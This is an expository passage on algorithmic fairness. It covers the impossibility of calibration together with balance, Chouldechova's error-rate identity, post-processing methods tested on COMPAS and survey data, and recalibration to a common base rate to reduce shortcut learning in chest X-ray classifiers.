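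Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can satisfy calibration and both halves of balance only if the features determine the outcome with certainty or the base rates are equal. This holds whether an algorithm or a judge assigns the scores, whether or not the rule uses randomness, and even if everyone's exact probability is known. Their example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women. Unless the test is perfect, either its probabilities are too high or too low for at least one sex, or the average risk it assigns differs between the sexes among carriers or among non-carriers.

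If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate satisfies all three conditions, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score that satisfies them may not exist. A calibrated score satisfies E[SY] = E[S²], so its average among positives is E[S²]/π, where π is the base rate. With equal base rates, balance therefore requires the score to have the same mean square in both groups. A score that separates people better in one group than in the other doesn't meet this requirement. Kleinberg and colleagues show that deciding whether an informative score can satisfy all three conditions is NP-complete if people with the same features must get the same score.

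Alexandra Chouldechova proved a parallel result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. In any group,

false positive rate = π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. This explains much of the COMPAS dispute. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 45 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. If the white defendants' precision and true positive rate had matched those of the black defendants, their false positive rate would have risen only to 27 or 28 percent because their base rate was lower, and most of the gap would have remained.

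### A linear score that escapes

The last step of the proof assumes that all scores lie between 0 and 1, but a linear score can fall outside that range. In the three-feature example, the score S with weights (1, 1, 1) averages 6 among positives and 2 among negatives in both groups. The score (S − 2)/4, which has weights of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.5, therefore averages 1 among positives and 0 among negatives in both groups, so it satisfies balance. It also satisfies mean calibration, because its group averages equal the base rates of 0.5 and 0.25. Balance and mean calibration together give four linear equations in the three weights and the intercept, and this score is the only solution.

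But the score is neither perfect nor calibrated. Suppose S has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 in every cell, so that the rescaled score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the positives then score above 1, which can't be a probability. If the bank raises negative scores to 0 and lowers scores above 1 to 1, balance still holds, because each class has the same score distribution in both groups. Positives now average about 0.80 and negatives about 0.20. Group 1 still averages 0.5, but group 2 averages 0.35 instead of 0.25, so mean calibration fails.

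Full calibration rules out this escape, because a calibrated score is an outcome rate and can't leave the range from 0 to 1. In fact, the quadratic condition E[SY] = E[S²] is enough, without any limit on the range. Balance and mean calibration imply that m⁺ = 1, so E[SY] = π. The quadratic condition then gives E[S²] = π. Since Y is 0 or 1, E[Y²] is also π, and

E[(Y − S)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[SY] + E[S²] = π − 2π + π = 0.

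The score therefore equals the outcome for almost everyone. The conflict appears once the bank adds one quadratic equation per group to the linear ones.

The theorem doesn't hold if sufficiency replaces calibration. Suppose group 1 receives only scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and group 2 only scores of 0.3 and 0.7. Sufficiency holds because the groups have no score in common, and the bank can give positives an average score of 0.6 and negatives an average score of 0.4 in both groups. Smola and Smola show that full separation does conflict with sufficiency. If S has the same distribution in both groups within each class, so does f(S). Since f(S) is also calibrated, it must be a perfect prediction.

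### Approximate balance

A bank might hope to come close to balance while staying calibrated. The breakdown of the parity gap into three parts shows how close it can come. Mean calibration fixes the parity gap at π₁ − π₂, and substituting this into the breakdown gives

π₁ × (gap among positives) + (1 − π₁) × (gap among negatives) = (π₁ − π₂) × (1 − group 2's gap between classes).

The left side is a weighted average of the two balance violations. The right side is the difference in base rates times a measure of how far the score is from perfect. For the imaginary bank with the two-valued score, both sides are 0.175, because group 2's repayers score only 0.125 higher on average than its defaulters. To bring both violations down to 0.05, the bank would need a far better score, with an average gap of at least 0.75 between group 2's repayers and defaulters.

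Smola and Smola derive an equivalent identity with an extra term that depends only on the difference between the two groups' errors in mean calibration. A bank therefore gains nothing by letting average scores miss the base rates by the same amount in both groups. They trace this result to 2024 work by Stewart and colleagues.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, with relative tolerances. If calibration and balance hold to within 1 percent, either the base rates differ by at most 0.105 or positives have an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups. With tolerances of 5 percent, these figures become 0.32 and 0.68, so the theorem no longer restricts a score for groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.25, which differ by only 0.25. The identity is more useful for a particular score because it gives the exact size of the violation.

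### What recalibration does to a balanced score

A bank might fit a balanced score and then recalibrate it in each group so that the numbers can serve as probabilities. Suppose the balanced score in the three-feature example is normally distributed with variance 4 in every cell. Its class means are 6 and 2, so the gap between them equals the variance. The formula for normal scores then gives the true log-odds of a positive outcome as S − 4 plus the log-odds of the group's base rate. The true log-odds are therefore S − 4 in group 1 and S − 5.10 in group 2.

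| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average score of positives before | 6 | 6 |
| Average score of negatives before | 2 | 2 |
| Average log-odds of positives after | 2 | 0.90 |
| Average log-odds of negatives after | −2 | −3.10 |
| Positives with a probability above 0.5 | 84% | 67% |
| Negatives with a probability above 0.5 | 16% | 6% |

Recalibration creates a gap of 1.10 (ln 3) between the groups in each class, equal to the difference between the log-odds of their base rates. Before recalibration, any single threshold on S gave both groups the same error rates. Afterwards, a lender that accepts everyone with a probability above 0.5 accepts 84 percent of group 1's positives and 67 percent of group 2's, and it also accepts a larger share of group 1's negatives than of group 2's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern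 at every common threshold for a calibrated score in groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent.

The bank could instead apply one recalibration to everyone. If the groups are equally large, the overall base rate is 0.375 and the recalibrated log-odds are S − 4.51. This keeps the error rates equal, but among people with a recalibrated score of 0.5, 62.5 percent of those in group 1 and 36 percent of those in group 2 have the positive outcome. If the two groups' original scores had equal averages within each class but different distributions, even a shared recalibration could break balance.

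### Calibration with one error constraint

Calibration leaves room for one half of balance. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, describe a score by two errors. One is how far positives fall short of 1 on average, 1 − m⁺, and the other is the average score of negatives, m⁻. They generalize the false negative and false positive rates. For a calibrated score, rearranging the mean calibration equation gives

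π(1 − m⁺) = (1 − π)m⁻.

In each group, a more accurate calibrated score reduces both errors in this fixed proportion. The bank can equalize one of the errors, or one weighted sum of them, across groups. It can equalize two different weighted sums, such as the two errors themselves, only if the score is perfect in both groups.

The method of Pleiss and colleagues makes the better score worse. For a randomly chosen fraction α of the group with the lower error, it replaces the score with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, as random choices between calibrated scores always do. The fraction is

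α = (error in the worse group − error in the better group) / (error if everyone in the better group got its base rate − error in the better group).

For example, take base rates of 0.5 and 0.25 again. In group 1, half of the people score 0.8 and half score 0.2. In group 2, a quarter score 0.7 and the rest score 0.1. If both scores are calibrated, positives average 0.68 in group 1 and 0.52 in group 2. To equalize these averages, the bank has to replace 8 out of 9 scores in group 1 with 0.5. The average for group 1's negatives then rises from 0.32 to 0.48, while group 2's stays at 0.16, so the gap among negatives doubles. The replacement removes most of the information about group 1 without giving anyone in group 2 a better score.

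Sometimes a calibrated score can't satisfy even the single constraint of balance for positives. Among calibrated scores, the constant score, which gives everyone in a group the base rate, has the largest errors, so the average score of a group's positives is never below its base rate. In the imaginary bank example, the two-valued score gives group 2's repayers an average of 0.65. Group 1's base rate is 0.8, so no calibrated score can give its repayers an average that low. To equalize the averages and keep the scores calibrated, the bank would have to predict better in group 2.

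Pleiss and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. They assumed that the original calibrated scores could not be improved without more data or features.

| Data | Groups | Error to equalize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes above $50,000 | Women and men | Shortfall among positives | Possible, but the other error's gap grew |
| Heart conditions, 906 adults | Middle-aged and older people | Weighted sum, with false negatives counting three times | Almost equal from the start |
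| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | Average score of negatives | Impossible |

On COMPAS, matching the error for black defendants would have required giving white defendants a score with larger errors than a constant score. The heart data only weakly support the method, because the scores barely needed changing.

Given the assumption about the original scores, no pair of calibrated scores satisfies the constraint with smaller errors than this method produces. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as bad news. Few doctors or judges would accept a procedure that discards what they know about randomly chosen people, and any alternative would make at least as many errors overall. The researchers advise practitioners to choose either calibration or equal error rates. For COMPAS, they suggest collecting more data or better features to improve the predictions for black defendants, which would reduce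 the disparity without making anyone's score worse.

### Equal error rates from calibrated scores

A lender that only approves or rejects applicants can have equal error rates across groups without balanced scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) requires a calibrated score and equal error rates for the decisions based on it at one cutoff. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this combination, because the two conditions apply to different quantities.

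Suppose a lender accepts 80 percent of positives (applicants who repay) and 20 percent of negatives in both groups, whose base rates are again 0.5 and 0.25. Among accepted applicants, the repayment rate is 0.8 in group 1 and 0.57 in group 2. Among rejected applicants, it is 0.2 in group 1 and 0.08 in group 2. If the lender scores each applicant with the repayment rate for their group and decision, the scores are calibrated, and a cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the decisions. Balance still fails, since positives have an average score of 0.68 in group 1 and 0.47 in group 2. The cutoff hides this difference because it accepts 80 percent of positives in both groups.

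Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this construction works whenever, in each group, accepted applicants repay at a rate at or above the cutoff and rejected applicants repay at a rate below it. With a cutoff of 0.6, the example would fail because group 2's accepted applicants repay at a rate of only 0.57. The bank would then need more informative features or have to accept a different mix of applicants. When the cutoff is very high or very low, hardly any decisions meet this condition other than rejecting or accepting everyone.

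A score with only two values per group discards a lot of information, so Reich and Vijaykumar look for the most accurate score that gives the required decisions. They first find the equal error rates that cost the lender least. Then they fix a list of possible scores and choose the probability of moving a person from each old score to each new one. Because the score values are fixed and only these probabilities are unknown, calibration becomes a linear constraint, and a linear program can find the probabilities that minimize the mean squared change in scores. The method uses randomization and requires each applicant's group.

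Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS with a cutoff of 0.54, the lowest score that ProPublica's analysis treated as high risk. The new scores were calibrated for both black and white defendants, and the two groups had equal error rates at the cutoff. This is consistent with the failure that Pleiss and colleagues report on the same data, because Pleiss and colleagues required equal average scores among people who did not reoffend, while Reich and Vijaykumar required equal error rates at a single cutoff.

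A second test used a US household survey with more than 1,800 features to predict who would be able to pay rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. The groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. The imagined lender treats a default as ten times as costly as turning away a good borrower, so its cutoff is about 0.9. Reich and Vijaykumar equalized only the true positive rates in this test.

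| Score | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all features | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 | 0.073 |
| Most accurate, without sensitive features | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 | 0.077 |

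The constraint raises the lender's losses by about 3 percent, while removing the sensitive features raises them by 14 percent and leaves a gap in true positive rates. Calibration does not add to the loss, which is also 0.532 for decisions that have equal true positive rates but are not based on a calibrated score. But the constraint makes good borrowers with more education less likely to get a loan.

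The error rates are equal only at the chosen cutoff, so they may differ again if another lender uses the same scores with a cutoff of 0.8. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can keep them equal across a range of cutoffs by giving nobody a score in that range, but this reduces accuracy and makes a solution harder to find. Precision also remains unequal, as in the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.57. A lender who wants equal precision can instead use the method of Benger and Ligett, which gives up equal error rates. They show that if the scores are miscalibrated by at most ε, the groups' precisions differ by at most 2ε.

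### Calibration to a common base rate

All these methods calibrate each group to its own base rate. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, question this approach. They study shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that is associated with the outcome in the training data but isn't a sign of it. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays often rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. These models may miss untreated patients, who have no drain.

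Kina and Petersen treat this as a consequence of calibration. Ordinary training tends to calibrate the score within groups, as Liu and colleagues showed. If most training images with a drain show a collapsed lung and most of those without one don't, a calibrated model must on average assign a high probability of collapsed lung to images with a drain and a low probability to the rest. On images where drains and collapsed lungs are unrelated, the model then overestimates that probability for patients with a drain and underestimates it for the others.

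They propose two remedies. The first is a training penalty equal to the mean of two spreads, the spread of average scores across groups among sick patients and the same spread among healthy ones. It is zero exactly when balance holds. One version computes the average scores over the whole training set rather than each small batch, which avoids the chance differences that probably compressed the scores when Parikh and colleagues used a similar penalty.

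The second remedy leaves the model alone and recalibrates each group as if it had the same base rate π*. In terms of log-odds, the adjustment is

new log-odds = old log-odds − log(π/(1 − π)) + log(π*/(1 − π*)).

In the example with normal scores, the calibrated log-odds were S − 4 in group 1 and S − 5.10 in group 2. Adjusting both to π* = 0.5 gives S − 4 in both groups, which restores balance. The choice of π* doesn't affect comparisons between people, because it adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds. Kina and Petersen fit a separate curve for each group on validation data, with weights that make sick and healthy patients count equally. The hospital must therefore know whether a patient has a drain when it uses the score, which the penalty doesn't require.

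A common base rate removes the conflict between calibration and balance, but it doesn't guarantee balance. Suppose normal scores are calibrated to a base rate of 0.5 in both groups, with a variance of 4 in one group and 1 in the other. The class means are then 2 and −2 in the first group but 0.5 and −0.5 in the second, because the score is more informative in the first.

### The chest X-ray experiments

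The main experiments used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Its labels for drains are incomplete, so Kina and Petersen trained a network to detect drains and kept only the images with its most confident predictions. In the training data, 75 percent of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75 percent of those without a collapsed lung had none. The test set contained 100 images, 25 for each combination of collapsed lung (present or absent) and drain (present or absent).

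They measured ranking accuracy (AUROC) on two halves of the test set. In the aligned half, sick patients have a drain and healthy patients don't, so the shortcut gives the right answer. The misaligned half reverses this pattern, so the shortcut misleads. They tested DenseNet, a network they retrained on the X-rays, and two large medical image models whose features they left unchanged. The table compares ordinary training with the same model after recalibration to a common base rate.

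| Model | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, before | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

Before recalibration, DenseNet ranked a sick patient without a drain above a healthy patient with one only 23 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Recalibration raised this to 73 percent without changing the order of patients within either group. In each half of the test set, patients with a drain are compared to patients without one, so shifting one group's scores relative to the other's is enough to change the result. This supports Kina and Petersen's conclusion that the network had learned real signs of a collapsed lung and that its reliance on drains had hidden them.

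The aligned figure fell from 0.995 to 0.73, but most of the lost accuracy had come from detecting drains. With about 25 images of each kind, a ranking accuracy of 0.73 has a standard error of roughly 0.07. A rise of 0.5 is much larger than this, but differences of a few hundredths between methods are not. For the other two models, the misaligned figure is higher than the aligned one after recalibration, so the correction may have gone too far.

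Kina and Petersen combine the two figures in a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Recalibration raised it from 0.37 to 0.73 for DenseNet, the best result of any method for that network. The training penalty scored higher than recalibration for MedImageInsight (0.83 against 0.80) but lower for MedSigLIP (0.76 against 0.81). On a second collection of X-rays, recalibration also did better than the alternatives, including a method that requires someone to mark the diseased region in each image. Combining recalibration with the penalty usually gave a slightly worse result than the penalty alone, and Kina and Petersen can't yet explain why.

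### Whether a base rate belongs in the score

Kina and Petersen conclude from these results that, in general, calibration within groups requires the model to treat the same evidence differently depending on the group. In the example with normal scores, two applicants with S = 5 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.48 only because their groups' base rates differ. They suggest that calibration to a common base rate may be a better goal, and leave its consequences for fairness to later work.

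But a difference in base rates can be informative. Suppose 20 percent of women and 5 percent of men carry a disease, and a test result multiplies anyone's odds by 4. A woman with this result then has a 50 percent chance of being a carrier, and a man has a 17 percent chance. Calibrating both to a common base rate of 12.5 percent would give each 36 percent. If doctors treat patients above 40 percent, women with this result would miss treatment they should have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that when a physician reads a clinical score with one threshold, calibration "is what makes the score usable at all".

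Using a common base rate also gives doctors and loan officers a reason to consider a person's group. A loan officer who knows the actual base rates can improve on the adjusted score by subtracting 1.10 from the log-odds of everyone in group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted calibration to remove this incentive.

The X-ray experiments don't settle the question, because half the patients in each group of the test set had a collapsed lung. A score calibrated to a base rate of 0.5 in both groups is therefore also calibrated in the ordinary sense within each group on that test set. The original model failed because it was calibrated to a population with different base rates. In a hospital where a drain makes a collapsed lung much more likely, the adjusted score would give the wrong probabilities, though it might still be better at finding untreated cases, which is what the hospital needs.

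For loans, the choice between calibration and parity or balance depends on where the difference in base rates comes from. If recorded defaults reflect worse treatment of one group by lenders or courts, calibration carries the effect of that treatment into the score. If the recorded difference is accurate, removing it from the score makes the score less accurate for both groups. Data on scores and outcomes can't distinguish these cases.

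Base rates may also respond to the decisions. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as repaying a loan, by weighing how hard it is to comply against what they stand to gain or lose from the decision (the stakes). If the stakes can differ by group, then for any two groups some informative decision rule achieves equal precision and equal error rates. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do this only if the stakes make the groups' base rates equal. Equal stakes can't do so if complying is harder throughout one group than in the other. The lender would have to offer one group larger rewards or threaten it with larger penalties, and so treat the groups unequally in another way.
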